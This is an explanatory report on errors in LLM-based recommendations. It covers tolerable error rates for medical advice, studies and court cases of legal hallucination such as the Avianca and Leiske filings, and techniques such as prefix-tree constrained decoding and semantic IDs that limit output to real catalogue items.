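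Newer models still make serious errors in urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded comparison of three models on questions from patients with breathing problems, found that GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated how urgently a patient needed care. Their major safety errors were concentrated in acute and high-risk cases, which an average over all questions would partly hide.

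### Setting a tolerable error rate

No single error rate is acceptable for all medical advice. A developer can work out a limit for each kind of error from how severe the injury would be, how likely someone is to notice the error, and who acts on the advice. Let T be the highest injury rate that the clinic will accept, *a* the chance that an error gets past everyone and someone acts on it, and *h* the chance that acting on it injures the patient. The error rate *p* must then satisfy

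p ≤ T / (a × h)

Suppose a clinic will accept one serious injury per 100,000 recommendations, and that one in 20 serious errors injures the patient if someone acts on it. The table shows how the acceptable rate of serious errors depends on who is involved. The second row uses the 58% adoption rate from Kenya. The third also assumes that a pharmacist checks each prescription and stops 90% of the remaining errors.

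| Who acts on the advice | *a* | Highest tolerable error rate | Error-free trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient alone | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 15,000 |
| A clinician | 0.58 | 1 in 2,900 | 8,700 |
| A clinician, then a pharmacist | 0.058 | 1 in 290 | 870 |

The last column applies the 3/*n* rule. Under these assumptions, the 1,469 Kenyan consultations would not have been enough to approve the tool for use by clinicians alone, even if they had contained no serious errors. The injury rates are made up, and a real clinic would have to estimate them, probably with wide margins of error. The calculation still shows which assumption the safety of the system depends on.

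Harms of different severity need separate limits, since a clinic might accept a mild rash a thousand times as often as a death. Under one combined limit, a system could make more life-threatening errors if it made fewer trivial ones. A developer could adopt the World Health Organization's definitions of severity, which Wu and colleagues' raters used.

The chance that someone notices an error depends on how it looks. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), a study of medical models used in a second language, argues that the harm from refusals and evident nonsense is partly self-limiting. An officer who has just written "FGC" will probably notice when the advice misreads it, but a plausible dose that is double the correct one shows no obvious sign of error. Wu and colleagues add that high accuracy can make users less likely to catch the remaining errors, which is known as automation bias. For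 example, if a better model halves the error rate from 4% to 2% but clinicians catch only 50% of errors instead of 80%, the rate of uncaught errors rises from 0.8% to 1%. The developer should therefore remeasure *a* after every major upgrade.

The limit should also reflect the care patients would receive without the tool. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* (Gorenshtein, Klang and colleagues, 2026) cites rates of harmful or inadequate advice on antimicrobial treatment of 13% to 16% for older models, compared with 1% to 4% for specialists. A hospital with its own specialists would have had no reason to accept such a model. For a clinic without specialists, the fair comparison is with its existing staff, and at Penda 37% of officers' first notes raised a safety concern.

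A very low limit also causes problems, because a model can avoid most harmful omissions by sending every patient to hospital. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) therefore measures unnecessary escalation separately from harm, and finds that physicians keep both low. Excessive warnings cause a similar problem. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions*, a study of intensive-care patients, found that ChatGPT-5 flagged far more interactions than the reference database UpToDate, but with lower specificity. Some of the extra warnings may have been correct, since UpToDate can be wrong, but staff would have had to read them all. Korom and colleagues found in testing that clinicians may begin to ignore alerts when the threshold is too low. Penda therefore reserved the red pop-up for problems with a high probability or severity of harm, and relaxed the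 rule for incomplete patient histories after it triggered too many red pop-ups.

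## What goes wrong when the recommendation is legal

In law, a system can recommend a precedent (an earlier court decision to rely on), a statute, or a course of action such as dropping a claim. Few researchers have studied legal recommender systems directly, so most of the evidence comes from chat assistants and from research tools, which look up legal documents and then write an answer with citations. Because these tools write text instead of only ranking real court decisions, as a search engine might, they can invent a decision or misdescribe a real one.

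### Invented cases, misused cases and outdated law

In 2023 two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to research a client's injury claim against the airline Avianca. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that their filing cited at least six cases that do not exist, including "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines". When the court and Avianca questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

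A tool can also cite a real case for something the court did not hold. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a tool for lawyers. The tool cited the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the claim that receiving the collateral for a fraudulent loan counts as the lender getting back part of the money, but the Court had held the opposite.

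The remaining error is relying on *law that has since changed*. On abortion restrictions, LexisNexis's assistant Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned but describes the old test.

Misused cases are the hardest of these errors to notice. A reader can search for a case by name to see whether it exists, and legal publishers mark decisions that later courts have overruled (although *Reynolds* carried a positive mark). A misused case passes both checks, so the reader has to open the decision, work out what the court decided and compare that with the claim.

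A reader may find a tool's words in the cited decision and still be misled. Westlaw's tool generated the claim that the court in *Bragg v. Linden Research* had recognised users' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the game *Second Life*. The decision contains almost those words, but the court was describing what the defendant had announced. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are subtler.

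Some errors fall between these categories. Westlaw's tool also described a nonexistent paragraph in the real federal bankruptcy rules. The paragraph supposedly made certain deadlines "jurisdictional", which would mean that a court has no power to hear a late complaint. A creditor who believed this might drop a claim that a court could still hear.

### Chatbots and commercial research tools

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, made the first systematic measurements of legal hallucination by asking four chat models direct questions about randomly chosen US federal cases. Hallucination rates ranged from 58% for ChatGPT 4 to 88% for Llama 2. The models did better on prominent cases, just as recommenders invent fewer films than toys. All four models are now obsolete and answered without looking up sources, so the figures are a historical baseline.

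Legal publishers claimed that retrieval-augmented generation had largely solved the problem, and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. In spring 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three legal research tools on 202 preregistered questions, ranging from bar exam problems to questions with a false assumption. They scored the answers by hand, counting a response as hallucinated if it made a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on one in three. GPT-4, which had no documents to consult, hallucinated more often than all three.

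These rates understate how often Ask Practical Law AI hallucinates when it gives a complete answer, because it gave no answer, or one without sources, to more than 60% of the questions. It answered only about 20% accurately, so nearly half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately, and about a fifth of its complete answers contained a hallucination.

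LexisNexis's promise may have been true in a narrow sense, because the links did lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could meet this standard by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* under every answer, relevant or not. When they asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real opinion by a different judge, probably because the search had matched "Luther" and "judge".

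Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool suppressed citations to cases marked as overruled but kept the text it had based on them. If so, a feature meant to exclude overruled law made it harder for readers to notice when an answer relied on it.

The results apply only to the products of early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon after the test.

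### Eight systems on European law

A more recent study, *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026), covers legislation instead of case law. Each of its eight systems combines one of two retrievers, BM25 or E5, with one of four language models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B or Llama 3.1 8B. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the question, while E5 compares vectors meant to capture meaning. The retriever passes ten passages to the language model, which writes the answer.

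The main test has 317 questions, 149 in English about the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference answers, and one legal expert checked them, according to the same team's *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). For a second test, an outside legal expert wrote another 142 questions, half on each law.

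The software RefChecker split every answer into single claims and checked each one against the reference answer and the retrieved passages. A claim counted as hallucinated if none of these texts supported it. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one hallucinated claim.

| System | GDPR, main test | Civil code, main test | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil code, expert's questions |
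|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| BM25 + GPT-4o | 30.9 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + Mixtral | 20.1 | 41.1 | not tested | not tested |
| BM25 + Llama | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| E5 + GPT-4o | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| E5 + Mixtral | 21.5 | 13.7 | not tested | not tested |
| E5 + Llama | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

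Hallucination rates are much lower per claim than per answer. With BM25, GPT-5 hallucinated 1.5% of its claims about the GDPR, but its answers contained 17.9 claims on average, so 20.1% of the answers included at least one hallucinated claim. A flawed answer most often had a single unsupported claim, though one answer from GPT-5 with E5 had nine.

Llama did badly in both tests, which broadly supports Das and colleagues' conclusion that the expert's questions confirm the main results. The results for the best system do not support it. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the civil code in the main test (8.3%), but its rate on the expert's questions was 33.8%, the same as for E5 with Llama. With 71 questions, the 95% interval around 33.8% runs from about 24% to 45%, so chance probably doesn't explain the increase. A law firm that had chosen its system by the main test would have missed E5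 with GPT-4o, which did best on the expert's questions about both laws.

Das and colleagues' definition of hallucination also leaves out much of what a lawyer would call misused law. In their main test on the GDPR, about half of the claims by GPT-5 with BM25 had no support in the reference answer. Nearly all of these, 47.5% of all claims, had support in a relevant retrieved passage, so they did not count as hallucinations. Many may be accurate extra detail, but others may apply a real provision to a situation it does not cover, which Magesh and colleagues would have counted as a hallucination. Because of this difference, the different laws and the automatic scoring, the new rates can't show whether legal tools have improved on one error in six questions.

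RefChecker, the automatic judge, is another weak point. Das and colleagues also report a "strict" rate that counts only claims the evidence contradicts. This rate should never exceed the ordinary rate, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code it is 16.6%, twice the ordinary 8.3%. When they compared RefChecker with an expert's labels on claims about the GDPR, only about one in 38 of the contradictions it flagged was real, and it found one of the seven real ones. The strict rates are therefore of little use, as is the conclusion drawn from them that GPT-5 avoids severe errors better than GPT-4o. The ordinary rates are more credible but still uncertain, because RefChecker missed 27% of the GDPR claims that the evidence supported.

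On the expert's GDPR questions, all six systems hallucinated more often when the question contained a false assumption than when it was a general research question. On the civil code, this was true of only four systems. One question asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which the GDPR does not require. Many systems answered as if the assumption were true. All three flawed GDPR answers from E5 with GPT-4o were replies to questions with a false assumption.

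Magesh and colleagues found that the commercial tools were most accurate on questions containing false assumptions. This may be partly because, for these questions alone, the researchers counted a refusal as correct if it mentioned that the tool had found no relevant sources.

### Precedents and statutes in Japan

Precedents seem to be much harder for language models than statutes. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 essay questions to o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which are all old models now. Each model answered every question three times: once from the question alone, once with sample answers to other questions, and once with sample answers plus the relevant statutes. A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or precedent in the 189 essays. A mention counted as hallucinated if its name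 or number did not match the real law or precedent, or if a quotation contradicted the original.

The models hallucinated 295 of their 441 mentions of precedents (66.9%) but only 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). This fits the theory that models do worst on facts that are rare in their training text, since the same few statutes probably come up often while many precedents appear in only a few documents.

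Supplying the statutes lowered the hallucination rate for all three models. The table combines statutes and precedents.

| Model | Question alone | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

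Adding the statutes to the sample answers cut Claude 3 Opus's hallucinated mentions by about two thirds. GPT-4o made one more false mention than before, and its hallucination rate fell only because it made more correct ones. The paper does not report statutes and precedents separately, so the added statutes may have done nothing to stop the models from inventing precedents. The set of statutes was also near-ideal, because a legally trained researcher had picked them by hand for each question. An automatic search would probably miss some.

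GPT-4o hallucinated least often when it had only the question, but it also got the lowest marks, averaging between 16 and 18 out of 100 in the three conditions. Its hallucination count was low partly because it seldom cited anything, and a legal argument needs authorities. The test also accepts a correctly named precedent cited for the wrong point, unless the essay misquotes it, so the true rate of unusable precedents may be above 66.9%.

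### One brief, from filing to sanction

A misuse of real cases came before the Delaware Court of Chancery in January 2026, in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, a dispute over the advance payment of legal fees. According to the judge's letter to the lawyers, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January. In their reply five days later, the defendants identified fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and hallucinated statements of law in the brief.

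The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted the next day that he had revised the brief with an AI tool without verifying its citations, and he filed a corrected version. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Because the cases were real and the quotation marks were gone, the corrected brief would have passed searches for invented cases and quotations while still misstating the law.

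The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a test of the tool, Perplexity Enterprise. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and did not check them himself before filing. Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports that he and the firm apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions.

In February the court ruled for the plaintiffs in the fee dispute but left the AI problem unresolved. It considered the possible consequences in a decision of 1 July, which Pileggi (2026) discusses in *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings*. In the final ruling, which Brinsa dates to 13 November, Vice Chancellor Lori Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. She spared the firm because it had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees.

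Penalties like this one are a poor measure of how bad the AI's mistake was, because judges also weigh what the lawyer did afterwards. In the Avianca case, the judge punished the lawyers partly for standing by the invented decisions. A judge at the federal district court in Delaware only warned a lawyer who had quickly disclosed his AI errors and taken full responsibility.

### Counting the court decisions

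Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has collected such decisions since April 2025. He had found 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database covers dozens of countries but is most complete for the United States, where court records are easier to get.

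An error rate can't be calculated from this total, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The total also leaves out hallucinations that both the court and the other side missed, and advice that never reached a court.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 in the fourth quarter by 23 November. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. Better tools are a plausible explanation, but the count would also fall if misused cases replaced invented ones. Suppose courts notice 80% of filings with invented cases but only 10% of those with misused cases. They would notice 90 if there were 100 filings of each kind. If filings with invented cases then halved and those with misused cases doubled, courts would notice only 60, although flawed filings had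 risen from 200 to 250.

### People without lawyers

Most decisions in Charlotin's database involve people who represented themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. These people often turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer.

One of them, Daniel Jaiyong An, asked the Delaware court to make a company hand over evidence. In April 2025 Vice Chancellor Will, who later decided the Leiske matter, wrote in *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc.* that several of An's citations were incorrect and that some of the authorities did not support his points. The law firm Morris James (2025) reports that others were fabricated and that An wrongly insisted he had confirmed them all. The judge denied his request because of the false citations, and the court then issued its *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI*.

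In another case, described by the law firm Ropes & Gray, a plaintiff with little experience of legal research said he had believed in good faith that his sources were accurate. The judge did not punish him but required him to submit a sworn declaration with any future AI-assisted filing that the AI-written parts were accurate. This requirement may make people more careful, but it doesn't give them a way to check their sources. The lawyers in the Avianca case blamed their limited subscription to a legal database, and someone without a lawyer may have no subscription at all. Even with the full text of a decision, a person without legal training may not be able to distinguish what the court decided from what one side argued.

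Laypeople are also more likely to start from a mistaken idea of the law, and Dahl and colleagues found that chat models often accepted such mistakes without correcting them. It is less clear that the tools handle laypeople's questions worse in general. Das and colleagues conclude that they do, but most of their own results show the opposite. They labelled each question in the main test as typical of a citizen, a civil officer or a legal expert. In 12 of 16 comparisons (eight systems on two laws), the citizens' questions led to fewer hallucinated answers than the experts' did. In one exception, Llama with BM25 hallucinated in 80% of its answers to citizens' questions about the civil code, compared with 26% for experts' questions. But GPT-4 wrote all of these questions, and those labelled as citizens' mostly asked for simple facts, such as the age at which a child can consent to data processing.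 A tenant facing eviction would probably ask something longer and vaguer.

For people without lawyers, the greater danger may be that nobody else checks the advice. In the Leiske case, the opposing lawyers read the cited cases within five days. If an assistant wrongly tells someone that the deadline for their claim has passed, they may never file it, and no opponent or judge will see the mistake.

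## Restricting the output to items that exist

Software that accepted only case names in a database of real decisions could not have given "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" to the lawyers in the Avianca case. A shop can likewise restrict recommendations to items in its catalogue. Some methods leave the language model unchanged and adjust its input or its finished text, while others control how it generates each token.

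### Listing candidates in the prompt

Most developers will start by listing the titles of candidate items in the prompt. A conventional recommender selects perhaps 20 items, and the LLM chooses among them. This needs no training, and it works with models that the developer can only use over the internet.

Giving the LLM a list of candidate items doesn't guarantee that it will return only items on the list, because it can miscopy a title, as GPT-4o occasionally did in the *Beyond Utility* test. The developer can remove such errors by numbering the candidates and asking the LLM for numbers, since software can easily reject a number that isn't on the list.

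The larger problem is that the LLM can't choose an item that the first recommender left out. If the item a user wants is among the 20 candidates only 30% of the time, even a perfect LLM will miss it 70% of the time. Listing the whole catalogue avoids this, but a large catalogue takes too many tokens. *Eliminating Out-of-Domain Recommendations in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a catalogue of 49,985 Amazon toys with titles of about 16 tokens each. Listing them all would take about 800,000 tokens per request.

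### Matching free text to the nearest item

Another option is to let the model write a title freely and then find the closest real item. *A Bi-Step Grounding Paradigm for Large Language Models in Recommendation Systems* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIGRec, a system that works this way.

1. The developer fine-tunes an LLM on users' histories, such as ten films and the film that came next.
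2. The LLM writes a title, which may be invented. Bao and colleagues give the example of "Iron Man (Sichuan dialect)", which might suit a viewer from Sichuan but may not exist.
3. The software turns the title into a vector and measures its distance from the vector of every item in the catalogue.
4. It recommends the items with the smallest distances.

Every recommendation then comes from the catalogue, but this requires a comparison with each item, which loses some of the advantage of generating an identifier directly.

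Bao and colleagues also tried moving popular items up the list. They rescaled the distances to run from 0 to 1, which gives D, and did the same for popularity, which gives P. The adjusted distance is

D / (1 + P)^γ

where γ sets how much popularity counts. With γ = 1, an item at distance 0.12 with a popularity of 0.5 moves to 0.08 and overtakes an unpopular item at 0.10. The nearest item has a rescaled distance of exactly zero, though, and zero divided by anything is still zero. Popularity can therefore reorder the rest of the list but never change first place.

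BIGRec's main weakness is that it always finds a nearest item, however far away that item is. A travel assistant built this way might replace "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" with Humantay Lake, a real place, with the canyon's description still attached. The developer should at least record the distances, and could have the system recommend nothing when the nearest item is too far.

### Blocking invalid tokens

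Constrained decoding stops the model from completing an invented title. The developer stores the catalogue as a *prefix tree*, in which titles that start with the same tokens share a branch. Suppose a bookshop sells only *Dune*, *Dune Messiah* and *Dark Matter*, and each word is one token. A title must start with "Dune" or "Dark". After "Dune" it can end or continue with "Messiah", and after "Dark" it can only continue with "Matter".

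At each step, the software sets the probability of every disallowed token to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. Suppose a customer has read *Dune* and *Dune Messiah*, and the model gives the highest probability to the next book in the series, *Children of Dune*, which the shop doesn't stock.

| Title so far | Allowed next | Model's own probabilities | After blocking |
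|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | Dune, Dark | Children 0.50, Dune 0.20, Dark 0.05, others 0.25 | Dune 0.80, Dark 0.20 |
| Dune | (end), Messiah | (end) 0.30, Messiah 0.10, others 0.60 | (end) 0.75, Messiah 0.25 |
| Dark | Matter | Matter 0.02, others 0.98 | Matter 1 |
| Dune Messiah | (end) | (end) 1 | (end) 1 |
| Dark Matter | (end) | (end) 1 | (end) 1 |

Multiplying the probabilities along the branches gives *Dune* 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, and *Dune Messiah* and *Dark Matter* 20% each. All three books exist, but the customer has already read *Dune* and *Dune Messiah*, so there is an 80% chance that the system will recommend a book they have read. If the developer removes those two from the tree for this customer, the system will always recommend *Dark Matter*, whether or not it suits the customer.

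The 20% for *Dark Matter* is also too high. The model gave "Dark" a probability of 5%, but almost all of that was for other titles, since it gave "Matter" only a 2% chance of coming next. The whole title therefore had a probability of 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%, compared with 6% for *Dune* and 2% for *Dune Messiah*. Scaling those three figures to add up to 100% gives *Dark Matter* about 1%. Rescaling at every step raised this to 20%, because the software chose "Dark" before taking into account the low probability of "Matter".

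*Vectorizing the Trie* (Su, Katsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that blocks invalid tokens without rescaling the other probabilities. Beam search would then rank the three books by their original 6%, 2% and 0.1%. Liao and colleagues' system does rescale, as does the one in *Speculative Decoding for Semantic-ID-Based Generative Recommendations* (2026).

The original probabilities of the three books add up to 8.1%, so nearly 92% of the model's probability was on titles the shop doesn't sell. A customer who receives *Dune* can't know this, but the developer can record the total before the software blocks anything. A low total is a warning that the recommendation may be poor.

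Early tokens matter most, because a wrong one rules out every item on the other branches. *Beyond Fixed Depths and Widths* (2026) reports that accuracy fell on all three datasets when the tree had more branches at each step but was no deeper.

The software also has to detect when to apply the tree, since a shopping assistant writes ordinary sentences as well as titles. Liao and colleagues fine-tune the model to write special markers before and after each item, and apply the tree only between them. They also tried prompting Llama 3 to write the markers without fine-tuning, but it still invented 2.6% of its computer games, 11.9% of its films and 4.2% of its toys, probably because it often left the markers out. In a separate test with longer conversations, it wrote the required ten opening markers in only 72%, 70% and 40% of its replies, while the fine-tuned model always did. Even a fine-tuned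 model can name an invented product outside the markers, where the tree doesn't apply.

### Codes in place of titles

Titles are awkward identifiers because they can be long and two items can share one. Rajput, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Recommender Systems with Generative Retrieval*, replaced them with semantic IDs in a system called TIGER. A text encoder turns each item's title, price, brand and category into a vector, and a second network compresses it to 32 numbers. The software then *quantises* this shorter vector, which means replacing it with the nearest entries from fixed lists called codebooks.

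To see how this works, suppose that an item's vector has only two numbers, (9, 5).

1. The nearest entry in the first codebook is number 7, which is (8, 4). Subtracting it leaves (1, 1).
2. The nearest entry to (1, 1) in the second codebook is number 1, which is (1, 0). This leaves (0, 1).
3. The nearest entry to (0, 1) in the third codebook is number 4, which is (0, 0.9).

The item's code is (7, 1, 4), and the three entries add up to (9, 4.9), which is close to the original vector. The first number captures the broad type of product and the later ones add detail, so similar items tend to have codes that start the same way. Quantising loses some detail, and *From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) cites evidence that it substantially changes which items count as close neighbours.

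Two items can also have the same code. TIGER therefore adds a fourth number, so two items coded (7, 1, 4) become (7, 1, 4, 0) and (7, 1, 4, 1). The recommender, a small network with about 13 million parameters, learns to predict the four numbers of a user's next item from the codes of the user's earlier items.

TIGER can produce a code that belongs to no item. For example, if only two items share the first three numbers 7, 1, 4, their codes end in 0 and 1, so (7, 1, 4, 2) belongs to neither. With 256 options in each of the four positions, there are about 4.3 billion possible codes. One of TIGER's test datasets has about 12,000 beauty products, so only about one possible code in 355,000 belongs to a product.

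In practice, a trained model seldom generates a code that matches no item. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Closing the Performance Gap in Generative Recommenders*, compared TIGER with their own model, MARIUS, without constraining the output of either. They counted such codes among the top ten predictions for every user.

| Dataset | Predictions | Invalid codes, TIGER | Invalid codes, MARIUS |
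|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 243,030 | 87 (0.036%) | 7 (0.003%) |
| Films and TV | 1,239,600 | 895 (0.072%) | 119 (0.010%) |
| Pet supplies | 5,948,000 | 261 (0.004%) | 14 (0.0002%) |

Lepage and colleagues conclude that constrained decoding is unnecessary in practice. Their results support this for their datasets, where invalid codes were rare and software could drop them and use the next prediction.

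In *LEGIT*, Fang, Liu and Saliba (2026) describe a system they are building for Uber Eats. Their model writes a whole page of search results, with 20 shops or restaurants and five items under each. When they turned off the prefix trees and their accompanying rules, none of the stores the model named existed, although every page was still correctly laid out.

The Uber catalogue has millions of items, and its codes have five positions with up to 8,192 options each, so only about one in 10 billion possible codes matches an item. The software also samples its tokens, whereas Lepage and colleagues used beam search, which favours likely ones. These differences probably don't fully explain a failure rate of 100%, and the model may also have learned the catalogue poorly. Developers therefore can't assume that a low failure rate on public datasets will hold on their own catalogue, and should count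 invalid codes there before leaving out the constraint.

### Scoring items without writing a name

Software can select the item so that the LLM doesn't have to generate its name or code. In one version of Liao and colleagues' system, the model writes an ordinary reply until it reaches the marker that opens an item. The software takes the model's internal vector at that point, converts it to the same form as the item vectors and finds the item whose vector is nearest. It inserts that item's title, and the model continues the reply.

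Unlike BIGRec, this method has no invented title to repair. To include a new product, the developer only has to add a vector to the index. But the choice depends on a single vector, and a small error in converting it can select the wrong item. Liao and colleagues argue that generating a title or code is more accurate because the model can use the user's history again at every token. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

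### Three methods on one model

Liao and colleagues' RecLM framework allows the closest thing to a fair comparison of these methods. They built three versions on the same model, Llama3-8B-Instruct: *RecLM-ret* looks up item vectors, *RecLM-cgen* writes titles constrained by a prefix tree, and *RecLM-token* writes semantic IDs constrained the same way. They tested each version on 10,000 users from each of three datasets, which cover Steam games, Amazon films and Amazon toys.

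The table gives the hit rate, the share of users whose next item was in the list of ten. The figures in brackets give the share of recommended items that were not in the catalogue.

| Method | Steam games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, free text | 3.8% (16.1%) | 0.5% (61.2%) | 0.3% (89.6%) |
| Llama 3, free text | 2.3% (15.3%) | 0.5% (52.5%) | 0.4% (91.0%) |
| BIGRec, rebuilt on Llama 3 | 4.0% (0) | 8.6% (0) | 4.1% (0) |
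| RecLM-ret | 6.0% (0) | 11.5% (0) | 6.0% (0) |
| RecLM-cgen | 8.7% (0) | 14.7% (0) | 6.6% (0) |
| RecLM-token | 7.3% (0) | 17.0% (0) | 7.1% (0) |
| SASRec, a conventional recommender | 6.9% (0) | 15.1% (0) | 5.9% (0) |

The hit rates are more useful than the zeros, because the zeros follow from how the systems work. Writing titles gave the highest hit rate for games, writing codes gave the highest for films and toys, and looking up vectors gave the lowest in every case.

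The three versions differ in more than the method, though. RecLM-cgen uses titles that another model has shortened and clarified, and RecLM-token had extra training that rewarded it for ranking the right item highly. With the original titles, RecLM-cgen's hit rates were 8.0%, 14.2% and 6.4%, still above RecLM-ret's. The advantage of generating titles over looking up vectors therefore doesn't depend on the rewriting, but it is less clear whether titles or codes work better.

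SASRec, which only ranks a fixed list, did better than RecLM-cgen on films and was not far behind elsewhere. A developer who only needs a list of products, without conversation, may not need an LLM to choose them.

Liao and colleagues also switched the constraint on for a model they had already fine-tuned, which isolates its effect better.

| | Steam games | Films | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented items | 1.75% → 0 | 17.48% → 0 | 35.85% → 0 |
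| Repeated items | 2.33% → 0 | 39.26% → 0 | 34.57% → 0 |
| Hit rate | 7.31% → 7.49% | 13.31% → 14.00% | 4.00% → 5.81% |

The constraint ensured that the recommended items existed and also made the recommendations more accurate, especially for toys. Some of the gain in accuracy must come from preventing repeats. The software does this by counting how often it has used each branch. In the bookshop, it could follow the "Dune" branch twice in one list but the "Dark" branch only once. When the training loss was also restricted to valid tokens, as in MSL, accuracy improved slightly more for films and toys but not for games.

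The rewritten titles bring back the problem the constraint was meant to solve. The rewriting model turned "Batman: Bad Blood" into "Batman: Dark Knight Down" and "The Martian" into "The Martian Stranded". A video called "X-Men-Apocalypse - The Cure/Come The Apocalypse VHS" became "X-Men: Apocalypse VHS (2017)", which sounds like the film released in 2016. Each new title is in the prefix tree, so it counts as a real item, but it shows the customer the name of a film that doesn't exist or points to the wrong film. The developer can avoid this by using the rewritten titles only internally and showing customers the originals.

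### Keeping up with the stock

When a product sells out, the developer can immediately remove it from the tree or the index without retraining the model. Adding products is also quick; Liao and colleagues took about four minutes to rewrite the titles of 10,000 new items and add them to the tree.

Filtering the finished list may leave nothing to show, though it would be simpler. Su and colleagues wanted to recommend only videos from the past seven days, which were about 20 million of the 100 million to one billion available. If the total was a billion, 2% qualified, and a model that picked 70 videos without regard to age would have a 0.98⁷⁰, or 24%, chance of picking none that did. When they restricted the output with a prefix tree of the 20 million recent videos, every recommendation was from the past seven days.

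Speed depends heavily on how the developer stores the tree. When Su and colleagues kept it in the computer's main memory, each step took 31.3 milliseconds longer, which more than tripled the running time. They then rewrote the tree as a table that the AI chip can read directly, and the delay fell to 0.033 milliseconds. Liao and colleagues' smaller system took 22% longer with the constraint in one test and generated tokens 5% to 8% more slowly in another.

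Rules that differ between users take longer to apply. For Uber Eats, a store must deliver to the customer's address, each item must be on that store's menu, and no store may appear twice, so the set of allowed tokens changes with every request and as the page fills up. A direct version of these rules made each token take about five times as long to generate, and Fang and colleagues reduced this to about 1.7 times. With a tree of real stores but no delivery or menu data, 99.7% of the stores on the page could not deliver to the customer, and every item was missing from its store's menu.

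Even an eligible code may not identify which item the system has recommended. At Uber Eats, about ten similar menu items share each code, and the software allows the code if any one of them is available. A later step has to pick the right one. Picking the wrong one may not matter much for two pizzas, but it would for drugs such as heparin and enoxaparin, which share a code.

The software can allow a new product as soon as the developer adds it to the tree, but the model's training data has no record of anyone choosing it. Su and colleagues tested the effect of this by hiding the newest 2% of Amazon products during training. Without a constraint, the model's first choice was never the new product that the user went on to buy. When they restricted it to new products, its first choice was right for 4.3% of users for beauty products, 1.2% for sports goods and 4.4% for toys, several times better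 than random guessing. This restriction made the task much easier, since a real shop doesn't know in advance that a customer's next purchase will be a new product. A shop could use the method to fill one "new arrivals" row.

A model's recommendations also get worse as it ages, even if it never outputs an invented item. As products leave the catalog, the model assigns more probability to blocked titles, and the software redistributes that probability among the remaining titles. The rate of invented items stays at zero, so the developer has to track accuracy or the blocked probability to know when to retrain.

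*Omni-SID* (2026) points out that, in tests, a system must not recommend a product that did not yet exist at the time of the test purchase, and suggests building a separate tree for each period. It also keeps separate counts of invalid codes, duplicates and items the user already has, because they have different causes.

### Domains without a complete catalogue

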